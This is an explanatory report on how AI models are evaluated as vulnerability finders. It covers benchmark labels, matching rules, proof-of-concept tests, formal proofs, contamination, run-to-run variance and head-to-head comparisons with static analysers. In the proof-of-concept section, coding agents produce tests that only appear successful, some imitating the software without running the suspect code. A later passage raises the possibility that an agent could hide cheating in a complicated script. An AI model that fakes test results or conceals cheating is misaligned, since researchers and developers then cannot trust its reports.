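The search covered more than 4,000 projects on three desktop machines and led to 187 confirmed memory errors. The researchers rated 160 of them high or critical severity, assuming the worst case for each, and were still reporting the bugs to maintainers when the paper appeared. The low cost applies only to the search, since they did not evaluate the stage in which stronger agents and people confirm the bugs.

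### Three models, one shared finding

Two models can read the same code and find different bugs, because so much depends on where each one looks. In November 2026, Echo, a company that sells hardened software, compared Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model GLM-5.3. Each model searched two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, using the same procedure. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) carries Echo's announcement.

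The three models made 446 reports. Mitchell (2026) explains in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that no input could reach, which left 121 distinct findings. Of these, 100 were reported by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

*Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) describes a JavaScript package in which faulty error handling could shut down a whole service. Only Mythos found the bug. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack.

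Echo ran each model only once on each project, so some of the disagreement it attributes to differences between models may be ordinary variation between runs. Semgrep got partly different reports from identical runs of the same agent. Running each model several times would have shown how much of the disagreement came from this variation. Echo also sells a service that uses several models together, so it benefits from the conclusion that one is not enough.

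Agreement between the models was not a good sign that a finding was real. All three initially flagged the same eight problems, and Echo's filtering removed seven of them. A team that kept only findings reported by at least two models would have kept 21 of the 121. Combining all three lists would have kept every finding but left far more to check.

The models also gave the same bug different severity ratings. GLM-5.3 rated one problem in the JavaScript package critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo rated it low after its own testing. The models rated 55 of the 121 findings high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit each one. It confirmed 31 as highly severe, found 11 that worked but did less damage than the model had described, and could not get the other 13 to work. The announcement gives the success rate as 26%, which is 31 of all 121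 findings, but Echo confirmed 56% of the 55 rated high or critical.

GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits for these tests. It was also one of the three models being compared and, according to Echo, the worst at judging what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 failures may therefore be real bugs for which GLM-5.3 could not write a working exploit.

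## How a reported bug is shown to be real

IRIS with GPT-4 had a precision of about 15% when its developers compared its warnings with past fixes, and 54% when they judged a sample by hand. The system was the same both times, so most of the difference comes from what they accepted as a real bug. Researchers can also use other kinds of evidence, from ready-made test programs to mathematical proof, but each kind can mislead.

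### Programs with planted bugs

The simplest ground truth comes from programs written to contain known bugs. The Juliet suite, originally from the US National Security Agency, has tens of thousands of small C, C++ and Java programs, most of which pair a flawed function with corrected versions. The OWASP Benchmark is a similar suite for Java web applications, and about half of its programs are safe. The programs' writers chose where to put the bugs, so the labels are nearly always right and researchers can calculate both precision and recall.

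However, a high score may not carry over to real code. The test programs are short, use few outside libraries, and often contain clues such as the string "moresafe" in the OWASP example. They also contain far more bugs than ordinary software, which inflates precision. A tool that flags 90% of vulnerable functions and 10% of safe ones has a precision of 90% on a test set that is half vulnerable, but only about 8% in a project where one function in 100 is vulnerable.

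### Labels taken from past fixes

CWE-Bench-Java, ReposVul, JLeaks and PrimeVul contain real bugs. Researchers build such sets by finding the change that fixed a known bug, labeling the old code faulty and treating the new code as safe. These bugs are more realistic than those in Juliet, but the labels are less reliable.

A change that fixes a bug often does other things too. Suppose the fix for the leak in `load_config` also tidies up `apply_settings`. A program that labels every changed function as faulty will include `apply_settings`, which never had a bug, and a model that correctly calls it safe will be marked wrong. PrimeVul therefore labels a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or the public description of the vulnerability names it. This removes many wrong labels but also tends to exclude bugs that span several functions. ReposVul uses a language model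 and conventional analysers to pick out the relevant changes, so some of those tools' mistakes may remain in the labels.

The fix can also be wrong. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes a flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code freed a user's record but could still use it afterwards. Heelan had proposed clearing the pointer to the record straight after freeing it, but then realised that a second connection could still use the record before the pointer was cleared. A benchmark based on that fix would have labelled vulnerable code as safe. Similarly, some of INFERROI's supposed false alarms were real leaks in methods that had supposedly been fixed.

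A label can be correct but impossible to work out from the code provided. For example, whether `load_config` leaks depends on what `read_file` does, so a model given only `load_config` has to guess.

### What counts as a match

Once researchers have a list of bugs, they need a rule for deciding whether a warning matches one of them. Suppose the list contains the leak at line 6 of `load_config`, and the fix adds a call to `free` just before that return. A tool warns that `buf` leaks at line 4, where there is nothing to free. The warning is wrong, but it names the right file, function, variable and kind of bug.

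| The warning counts as a hit if | Result |
|---|---|
| it is in a file that the fix changed | Hit |
| it is in a function that the fix changed | Hit |
| its route passes through the lines that the fix changed | Miss |
| its explanation matches the cause of the known bug | Miss |
| it disappears when the tool examines the fixed version | Miss |

The first two rules give credit for a mistake, but a strict rule can reject a correct warning. Some analysers report a leak at the line that reserves the memory, which is line 2 here. If the rule requires the warning to be on a changed line, a correct report there counts as a miss.

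The published tests use different rules for counting a reported bug as real. IRIS required a route through changed code, Creed required a correct explanation, and Anthropic required an input that made the old and new versions behave differently. IRIS's result of 55 out of 120 and Creed's 39 out of 50 are hard to compare because the rules, bugs and models all differed.

Finding the bug is also separate from having good precision. *QLCoder* reports a successful query for one rare type of cross-site scripting with a precision of only 0.052, so a developer would read about 19 results to find a correct one. For three vulnerabilities that exposed private information, the queries had an average precision of 0.667, but none met the standard for success.

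### Warnings that are not on the list

Most benchmarks list only some of the bugs in a project. Suppose a tool gives 40 warnings, of which eight match listed bugs, eight identify real but unlisted bugs, and 24 are false. Its true precision is 40%, but its measured precision is 20% if every warning that doesn't match a listed bug is counted as false.

How reports are checked matters most for a tool that finds unknown bugs. Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 on a larger part of ksmbd to see whether it would find a known flaw, and one report described a new, related flaw, later assigned CVE-2025-37899. A researcher who checked the reports only against the known flaw would have counted that report as a false positive.

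Some papers avoid the problem by counting only new bugs that maintainers have confirmed. Such a count is good evidence that a tool is useful, but it doesn't measure recall. Fifty confirmed bugs would be an excellent result in a program with 60 bugs and a poor one in a program with 5,000. The count also grows with the amount of code searched and the number of reports checked.

If two methods search the same program independently, the overlap between their results gives a rough idea of how many bugs it has. Phoenix found 31 bugs in PyTorch and two fuzzers found 20, with one in common. If the fuzzers' 20 bugs are a fair sample, Phoenix found about one in 20 of PyTorch's bugs, which would put the total at about 620. This figure is not much better than a guess, because it depends on a single shared bug and the two methods are suited to different kinds of bug.

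### Reviewers, models and maintainers

Someone still has to judge the warnings that match no known bug. Human reviewers can consider how people actually use the program, but they are slow and make mistakes. In the BugLens test, they misjudged four of the real bugs.

Reviewers may also need to know exactly which rules apply. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a false report that the program Wasmtime broke a rule of the Rust language by copying zero bytes from a null pointer. The rule had changed between two versions of Rust's documentation, and a reviewer who consulted the older one could easily have accepted the report.

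A language model can label thousands of warnings cheaply. Codex did this for *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, and people then checked samples of its labels. Without such checks, even a fairly accurate model can distort a tool's measured precision when real bugs are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 warnings are real and the model labels 90% of each kind correctly. It will label 45 real warnings and 95 false ones as real, so the tool's precision will appear to be 14% when it is 5%. The distortion may be worse if the model tends to make the same mistakes as the tool.

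Confirmation by a program's maintainers is stronger evidence, because they know what the program is supposed to do and have little reason to take on unnecessary work. But "confirmed", "acknowledged" and "fixed" mean different things. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities found by its models, of which maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, according to the company's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). "Acknowledged" here means only that the maintainer has responded to the report (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

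Few of the reported bugs have been patched, but the other reports may still be correct. Patches take time, and maintainers have been receiving more reports than before. A maintainer may also agree that a bug is real but decide not to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code.

The number of CVEs is also an unreliable measure of how many real bugs were found. The Anthropic dashboard lists two CVE numbers for a single finding in the operating system FreeBSD, and many real bugs never receive a CVE number.

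### Tests that trigger the bug

A small program or input that triggers the bug is easier to check than a written explanation. A developer can run it to see whether the bug occurs, then run it again later to confirm that the fix works. Zhao and colleagues built AnyPoC to generate such tests automatically from bug reports.

The researchers ran AnyPoC on about 2,700 bug reports that a language model had produced for 12 large programs, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. Most of the reports were wrong or duplicates. With AnyPoC's help, three of the researchers identified 121 new bugs among them. Developers have confirmed 108 of these and fixed 92, and they have added 46 of the generated tests to their own test suites.

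AnyPoC's tests can demonstrate bugs that do not cause a crash. One such bug was in the part of Firefox that converts JavaScript into fast machine code. For certain strings of digits, the fast code always failed and Firefox fell back on a slower method. The answer was still correct, so a test that checked only the answer would have passed. AnyPoC's test measured the time instead, which was 165 milliseconds for the affected calculation and 5 for a similar one.

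Zhao and colleagues also compared AnyPoC with ordinary coding agents on 96 true and 96 false bug reports. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex, and AnyPoC ran on each in turn:

| System | True reports with a valid test (of 96) | True reports with an invalid test (of 96) | False reports rejected (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 51 | 4 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 6 | 82 |
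| Codex | 47 | 40 | 14 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 | 2 | 92 |

The ordinary agents almost always produced something that looked like a successful test, even when there was no bug. Some of the invalid tests were separate programs that imitated the software and never ran the suspect code. Others called internal functions in ways that no user could, or failed for an unrelated reason. A test is therefore weak evidence of a bug until somebody has checked what it does.

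Claude Code cost $4.67 per report when given a second attempt at each, close to AnyPoC's $5.02. The two attempts together produced valid tests for 56 true bugs, still fewer than AnyPoC's 62. They also left 366 tests for a person to check, while AnyPoC left 82.

Half of the false reports were ones that AnyPoC had already rejected, which could have inflated its score. The effect seems to have been small, because AnyPoC also rejected most of the other 48 false reports, 40 with Claude Code and 47 with Codex. Those reports came from people, and developers had rejected them.

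The choice of true reports may have favoured AnyPoC. Half of them came from its own bug search, where a bug was more likely to be recognised as real if AnyPoC could trigger it. On the 48 true reports from people, AnyPoC produced valid tests for only 24 with Claude Code and 26 with Codex, while Codex alone produced them for 24. Judging by these reports, AnyPoC's main advantage over Codex was in rejecting false ones.

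AnyPoC also failed to produce a valid test for about a third of all the true bugs. A team that discarded every report without a test would miss those bugs. People would still need to review the tests AnyPoC does produce, because at the rejection rates in the table, 2,500 false reports would leave between 100 and 370 invalid tests.

### What a proof covers

Tests can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none, which a proof can do within limits. In a machine-checked proof, a small trusted program verifies every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

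Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs build on existing fuzz tests, the small programs that connect a fuzzer to a library, but each proof covers every input that meets its conditions.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that 239 fuzz-test programs exit normally on all inputs under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. If an analyser warned that such an input could trigger a memory-safety error through one of these programs, the proof would show that the warning was false.

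The guarantee does not cover library code that the test program never calls, or larger inputs. It also assumes that the mathematical model of Linux and the RISC-V processor is accurate. In some cases, Claude had to patch a bug before it could complete the proof, so the result applies to the patched code, not the version people were already using. A no-crash guarantee also does not rule out bugs that let the program exit normally. The leaking version of `load_config` would satisfy it, because a small leak does not stop the program from finishing.

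The property being proved is as important as the proof. For example, a team might prove that only logged-in users can open an invoice. If nobody specified that the invoice must also belong to the user, the proof can be correct even though any customer can read everyone else's invoices.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the head of Claude Code used Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise some of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but argue that this does not show that the rest of the software is correct. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, but their argument follows from how proofs work.

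*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much people still have to trust. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that state the security properties and describe how the processor works. The proof checker cannot check whether those lines match what people want or how real processors behave. Reviewing them is a lot of work, but far less than also reviewing the proofs, which are about 250 times as long.

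### Bugs that the model has seen before

Scores on public benchmarks can also overestimate how well a model works on new code. Its training data may include a description of a bug, or even the fix, so the model could give the right answer from memory.

The usual test for contamination is to use bugs that became public after the model's training data was collected. *QLCoder* added 65 vulnerabilities from 2025 to the older ones in CWE-Bench-Java, although the researchers could use only 24 of them to test IRIS, which supports just 11 kinds of weakness. If a model does worse on the newer bugs, the reason may be contamination, or the newer bugs may be harder. Such a set also goes out of date, because a vulnerability from early 2025 that was new to that year's models may be in the training data of models released in 2026. Disguising the code, as Klieber and colleagues did, or asking the model what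 it remembers about a bug can also miss contamination.

Agents with internet access can look up the answer during the test. Zhao and colleagues had to allow this because the agents needed documentation and other software. Two of the researchers read every record of the agents' actions and found no cheating, but they acknowledge that an agent could have hidden it in a complicated script.

Finding a bug that nobody knew about is the best evidence that a model is not just remembering known bugs, although the model might still be copying a pattern from a similar one. For example, one reader of Heelan's post pointed out that the new ksmbd flaw closely resembled the one Heelan had been using as a test.

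### Eight runs in a hundred

A single run can also mislead, because a model's answers vary between runs. Heelan's test with o3, a model from April 2025, measured how much they can vary. Heelan had found the first ksmbd flaw by hand. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, a short description of ksmbd, and an instruction to look for code that uses memory after freeing it. He also told it to report nothing rather than risk a false positive, though he had not tested whether this helped.

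o3 found the flaw eight times in 100 identical runs. It reported no bug in 66 runs, and 28 reports were false positives. (The figures total 102, perhaps because some runs gave more than one report.) A researcher who tried o3 once would probably have concluded that it could not find the flaw.

If each run has an 8% chance of success, the chance of finding the flaw at least once is 22% with three runs and 57% with ten. Reaching 90% takes 28 runs, which would also produce about eight false reports. Two benchmarks could therefore give the same model very different scores if one allowed a single run per bug and the other counted a bug as found when any of several runs succeeded.

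Variation between runs also makes it hard to compare models. In 100 runs each, o3 found the flaw eight times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never. Heelan describes o3's result as a two- to threefold improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but two equally good models would differ by this much or more about one time in five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may still be able to find the flaw, since its true success rate could be as high as 3%.

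The amount of code also mattered. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in one of 100 runs. At that rate, it would need about 230 runs for a 90% chance of finding the flaw.

Narrowing the search can make the results much more consistent. In a later test, noperator's *slice* used CodeQL to list 1,722 places where ksmbd might use freed memory. A limit on the distance between functions reduced these to 217. GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, then cut the list to about nine, and GPT-5 examined those in detail. The process found the flaw in all ten runs, at an average cost of $3.35.

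CodeQL's standard queries had missed this flaw, so noperator wrote a new query while knowing which bug it had to find. The result therefore doesn't show that the process would find an unknown flaw every time. GPT-5 is also newer than o3, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the narrower search.

### The missing false alarms

Heelan published the 92 unsuccessful runs along with the eight successful ones, and Zhao and colleagues gave the number of reports they started with. Many announcements describe only successes. Bruce Schneier and David Lie made this complaint about Claude Mythos Preview in an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. Anthropic had described thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system.

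Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198. Schneier and Lie considered this impressive but incomplete. They noted that similar models that detect almost every real bug also report convincing but imaginary ones in patched code. Without the false alarm rate, readers cannot tell whether the published examples are typical or how much expert work it took to find them.

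Anthropic has since published figures that address part of the objection. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and judged 90.8% of those reviewed to be real. By 2 November, Mythos and other Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 (94.2%) real. The rate stayed high as the number of reviews more than tripled, so the early successes were probably not a few lucky examples.

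The 94.2% still cannot be applied to all the candidates, because only about one in six has had an outside review and Anthropic gives priority to those that appear most serious. The overall precision would be 16% if every unreviewed candidate were false and 99% if every one were real. The lower extreme is very unlikely, but the published figures do not narrow the range further.

The rate also includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic engaged the six firms that did the reviews and acknowledges that they may sometimes be wrong. Another 3,225 findings, more than half of those reported, went straight to maintainers without this outside review.

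Anthropic also publishes a ledger that makes it harder to change the description of a finding later without being noticed. For each finding the company has reported or plans to report, the ledger contains a hash, a short code calculated from the details of the bug. When the details become public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. Withdrawn findings stay in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. But in November the ledger had only 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the rest were false alarms.

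Schneier and Lie also raised the concern that models may be much less reliable on software for medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks. Models probably work best on software like the code they were trained on, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. These figures cannot settle the concern because Anthropic's dashboard covers only open-source projects. A hospital or bank has no comparable figure for its own software.

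## Comparisons with conventional analysers on the same code

To learn whether language models find more bugs than conventional analysers, researchers have to run both on the same code and score them the same way. The few studies that do this reach quite different answers, depending on program size, the age of the models and the origin of the bugs.

### Small models and small programs

In *Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools and Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran 15 conventional tools and 12 open models on Java, C and Python repositories with known vulnerabilities. The Java repositories alone contain nearly four million functions, and running a commercial model on all of them would have cost too much, so they used models with at most eight billion parameters and asked about one function at a time.

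The best result from a conventional tool was CodeQL's on C, where it marked at least one faulty function for four of the nine test vulnerabilities. No conventional tool marked more than 5.2% of all functions. A version of Llama 3 trained for the task marked at least one faulty function for all eight Java vulnerabilities, but it marked 22% of all functions. The average Java repository in the study has about 46,000 functions, so a developer would have had about 10,000 to read.

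A year later, the models were much better but the test was much easier. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, used ten C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection, hard-coded passwords and outdated libraries. This table gives their published F1 scores, which are averages over the ten projects, next to scores calculated from the total numbers of warnings:

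| Tool | Warnings | Correct warnings | Recall (of 63) | Published F1 | F1 from totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 33% | 39% | 47% |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 67% | 55% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 76% | 75% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 83% | 75% | 78% |

The published averages give a tool zero precision for any project where it issues no warnings. SonarQube issued none on four projects, so its average precision is only 57%, although 13 of its 15 warnings were correct. The models lead on both the averages and the totals across projects, but Snyk Code, which combines rules with machine learning, comes much closer to them on the totals.

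None of the projects has more than 5,400 characters of code, roughly two printed pages. The models received each project whole in a single prompt, so they never had to search for the relevant file. They gave the wrong line numbers every time, an error that Gnieciak and Szandala excused. Some false positives were claims that a library was out of date when the project used the latest version, probably because that version came out after the model's training.

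### Eleven tools on 265 known vulnerabilities

The fullest comparison is *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, which Fengjie Li, Jiajun Jiang and colleagues released in January 2026 and have since revised and enlarged. It compares five specialised systems (IRIS, INFERROI, KNighter, LLMDFA and RepoAudit) and two coding agents (Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6) against four conventional tools (CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and the Clang Static Analyzer). Each specialised system ran once with the model from its original paper and once with GPT-5.4.

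The first test measured recall on 265 known vulnerabilities of eight kinds, 110 in C or C++ and the rest in Java. In Java, Claude Code found 82%, Codex 64% and CodeQL 14%. The agents also had the highest recall overall. They did worse when the faulty code was in a large, complicated file.

The specialised systems did worse than the agents even when they used the same model as Codex. In C and C++, RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 found only two vulnerabilities and KNighter none. Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed procedure can keep a capable model from using its abilities. In RepoAudit, for example, if the model makes a mistake when extracting a path, the mistake carries over into the verdict.

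The specialised systems still compared well with conventional tools on most kinds of Java flaw. The January version of the study gives these results for IRIS and INFERROI, both using GPT-4:

| Kind of flaw | System with a language model | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | IRIS, 19 of 51 | 16 of 51 | 6 of 51 |
| Command injection | IRIS, 6 of 13 | 0 | 1 of 13 |
| Cross-site scripting | IRIS, 7 of 31 | 1 of 29 | 0 |
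| Code injection | IRIS, 6 of 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource leak | INFERROI, 31 of 50 | 5 of 50 | Not tested |

As in the original IRIS paper, the gap was smallest for path traversal. LLMDFA found none of the 44 vulnerabilities it was tested on. In 42 cases, the model did not correctly identify the project's sources and sinks. LLMDFA's prompt contains a few examples, and the model tended to produce labels that resembled them. IRIS avoids this by asking the model about the project's own candidate functions.

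### Supplying the missing specifications

One of the missed bugs closely resembles the leak in `load_config`. A function in Linux allocates a network buffer with `dev_alloc_skb`, then returns early on one path without releasing it. CodeQL's standard rules recognise `malloc` and `calloc` but not `dev_alloc_skb`, so CodeQL does not track the buffer. In the January version, CodeQL missed all 64 C and C++ vulnerabilities, and Li and colleagues attributed 62 of them to gaps like this one.

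The revised version tested this explanation by giving the tools correct specifications for memory leaks, stating which functions in each project allocate memory and which release it. CodeQL's recall rose from 6% to 56%, and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%.

CodeQL therefore scored low mainly because it lacked specifications, not because it traced data poorly. With the right specifications it found about nine times as many leaks, which supports the approach taken by IRIS and INFERROI. But it still missed 44% of the leaks, and Claude Code found more without the specifications than CodeQL did with them. An agent can read the code of `dev_alloc_skb` and work out the missing specification itself.

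The 56% is probably close to an upper limit for CodeQL with model-generated labels, because those labels would contain mistakes. RepoAudit's results also suggest how much correct specifications matter. In the January version, Li and colleagues gave it the exact starting and ending points, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it found 27 of 64 vulnerabilities in C and C++. That is far better than two of 110, although the model and the set of bugs also differed.

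Even with correct specifications, RepoAudit missed 13 of the 64 because the model misread complicated control flow, such as nested branches and jumps. It missed another 11 because they depended on the timing of parallel operations.

### Warnings on current projects

Recall on known bugs does not measure how many false warnings a developer would have to read. Li and colleagues therefore ran the tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects, ranging from 1,700 lines of Linux driver code to the six million lines of Keycloak, a login service. They searched each for one kind of flaw. Of the 6,442 warnings they examined, 5,896 (92%) were false.

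In C and C++, the false discovery rate was 9% for Codex, 74% for Claude Code and 86% for CodeQL. In Java, it was 32% for Codex and 82% for Claude Code. Across all 24 projects, Codex gave 44 warnings, nine of them false, while Claude Code gave 131, of which 103 were false. That leaves 35 correct warnings from Codex and 28 from Claude Code.

This is surprising, since Claude Code had found more of the known Java vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have memorised some of the known ones, or the labels on the new warnings may have favoured Codex. The difference between 35 and 28 is also small enough to be due to chance.

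Li and colleagues report that Codex made 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code made 21, and suggest that Codex investigated each warning more thoroughly. However, Claude Code made nearly twice as many tool calls in total, 2,702 against 1,415. Codex's ratio is higher because it gave so few warnings, and many of its calls may have gone into searches that produced no warning.

On 12 Java projects, IRIS gave about 2,800 warnings with GPT-4 and 268 with the newer GPT-5.4. Of the 268, 57 were correct, but all 57 concerned path traversal, and 41 came from one project, the e-learning platform OpenOLAT. Every warning was false on the nine projects that Li and colleagues searched for other kinds of flaw. INFERROI did not improve in the same way. With GPT-5.4 it gave 1,068 warnings on three projects, and 338 of the 352 examined were false.

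CodeQL did worst on the multimedia program gpac, where it gave 6,345 null-pointer warnings. Of these, 4,827 came from calls to functions that never return null when used as intended. The project's developers leave out the null check on these calls by convention, and CodeQL warns at each one. RepoAudit did not report these calls because its model inferred from the surrounding code that they were safe. An engineer could also have removed the warnings by adding the convention to CodeQL's rules.

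### Why the warnings were false

Li and colleagues assigned each false warning a main cause. This table gives the shares for all tools together and for three of them:

| Main cause | All tools | CodeQL | IRIS, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating harmless code as a source, a sink or another part of the bug | 63% | 16% | 55% | 42% |
| Not following the code into other functions or files | 15% | 36% | 5% | 19% |
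| Overlooking a check, a sanitiser or a release of memory | 9% | 9% | 21% | 18% |
| Following an impossible order of statements | 7% | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| Ignoring conditions on values | 4% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Other | 2% | 3% | 9% | 3% |

A Linux sound driver provides an example of the most common cause. The driver is written in C and has a variable called `new`, which holds a small number that the code has just calculated. In C++, `new` is a keyword that reserves memory, and the model behind RepoAudit treated the variable as a pointer that might be null. IRIS made a similar mistake when it labelled `Map.put()`, Java's ordinary method for storing an item in a table, as a sink, which caused many false warnings.

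Claude Code falsely reported a memory leak in a Linux kernel function that can return early without releasing memory it has reserved. When that happens, the calling function releases the memory. In another case, the text editor Vim has two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the operating system Haiku. A model wrongly treated both as callable in a single run of the program, but each copy of Vim contains only one of them.

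The overall shares depend heavily on how Li and colleagues counted. IRIS with GPT-4 produced nearly a third of all the false warnings, and 88% of its false warnings came from misidentified code. Excluding this tool lowers the overall share for misidentified code from 63% to 52%. When a warning had several causes, the researchers assigned the first that applied in a fixed order, starting with misidentified code. In the January version, where people labelled 363 false warnings and no single tool dominated, the most common cause was failing to follow the code far enough (37%), and misidentified code accounted for only 19%.

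CodeQL was much more likely than the language model systems to ignore conditions on values, such as a test that makes a path impossible. The language model systems more often missed a check or a release that was in the code, as they had in the comprehension tests. A filter that removes one tool's false positives may therefore remove few of another's.

### The price of a scan

These are the average costs and times per project. The costs are what the researchers paid for the models:

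| Tool | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | $85.15 | 3.3 hours |
| LLMDFA, GPT-5.4 | $58.29 | 25 hours |
| INFERROI, GPT-5.4 | $12.99 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $9.67 | 13 minutes |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | $5.38 | 15 minutes |
| KNighter, GPT-5.4 | $2.36 | 1.7 hours |
| IRIS, GPT-5.4 | $2.02 | 36 minutes |
| Clang Static Analyzer | None | 1 hour |
| CodeQL | None | 21 minutes |
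| SpotBugs | None | 3 minutes |
| Semgrep | None | Under 1 minute |

The averages cover different projects, because some tools handle only Java and others only C and C++. They also cover one kind of flaw per project, so searching a project for all eight kinds would cost more.

RepoAudit's cost is hard to predict. Its developers reported an average of $2.54 per project with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues, using the same model, paid an average of $172.77 and as much as $1,247.66 for one project. Their projects were about four times as large on average but cost 68 times as much to analyse. The number of prompts depends on how many suspicious values RepoAudit has to follow, as well as the number of lines.

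The agents were slightly faster than CodeQL on average, but only because they read selected parts of the code. Reading all of Keycloak would take about 60 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), at roughly ten per line. Neither agent used more than 15 million on any project, even counting text it sent to the model repeatedly.

For all three tools, the developer's time spent checking warnings would normally cost more than the model. Codex cost about $129 for all 24 projects, or $3.70 per correct warning, and Claude Code about $232, or $8.30 per correct warning. IRIS cost only about 43 cents per correct warning. But a developer would have to read nearly five warnings from IRIS or Claude Code to find a correct one. At the ten minutes per warning that Tencent's reviewers reported, that would take about 47 minutes, compared with 13 minutes for Codex.

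### How fair the test was

Codex decided which of the 6,442 warnings were real, including its own 44. People checked a sample of its decisions, but an agent that misreads code when searching for bugs may misread it the same way when judging its own warnings. Codex's low false discovery rates are also based on very few warnings. In C and C++, it judged two of its 22 warnings false, and if it was wrong about three of the other 20, the rate would be 23% instead of 9%. Even if every decision is correct, the rate on other projects could easily be close to 30%.

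People also checked 425 of the causes that Codex assigned to false warnings and agreed with 88% of them. Most of the disagreements were about which of several causes was the main one.

The conditions disadvantaged some tools more than others. KNighter received only 18 past fixes to learn from, so its score of zero is little evidence of what it could do with thousands of fixes from the kernel's history. The researchers ran each language model system only once, although results can vary greatly between runs.

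The conventional tools used their stock rules. Many teams use them this way, but a company with a security group may write its own rules. The memory-leak experiment shows that better specifications can greatly improve recall. Reducing false positives may be harder. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reviewed 500 false positives from Java projects, identified five groups of causes and refined the queries to avoid them. The new queries removed more than 80% of the reviewed false positives but only 16% of those in the full set, and they lost one in eight of the known real vulnerabilities.

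The models may have had their own advantage on the known vulnerabilities, which could have been in their training data. Li and colleagues found no sign of this contamination in the records of the models' work but could not rule it out. Contamination is less likely for 21 of the 24 current projects, because the versions tested were newer than August 2025, the reported end of the training data for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But much of the code in those versions is older.

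Any test based on known vulnerabilities may also be biased against conventional analysers. Many open-source projects already run free analysers such as CodeQL, and developers can fix the flaws these tools report before anyone publishes them as vulnerabilities. Public records would then contain a disproportionate share of flaws that conventional tools miss. None of these studies measured this effect, but it could partly explain CodeQL's 14%.

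### Newer models against a commercial analyser

A later test puts a conventional tool level with a newer model. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) comes from Snyk, the company that sells Snyk Code, and uses 20 applications with 108 known flaws:

| Tool | Known flaws found (of 108) | Reports | Reports that match a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 | 21% |
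| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 114 | 75% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 with access to Snyk's tools | 80 | 97 | 82% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 73 | 98 | 74% |

The difference between 89 and 85 is well within the margin of error. Snyk Code produced nearly four times as many reports, although some of the 336 that matched no known flaw may still be correct. Opus 5 produced fewer unmatched reports when it had access to Snyk's tools, but it also ran at a lower reasoning setting in that test, so the cause is unclear.

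Three versions of OpenAI's Codex Security were credited with only 34 to 45 of the flaws. According to the study, much of this gap arose because the matching rule did not count flaws reported on a different line from the one in the reference list.

Snyk has an interest in showing that its analyser is still useful, but its results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. Snyk Code also found twice as many flaws as CodeQL in the C# projects, so a low score for CodeQL does not mean every conventional analyser would do as badly.

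### How far the findings overlap

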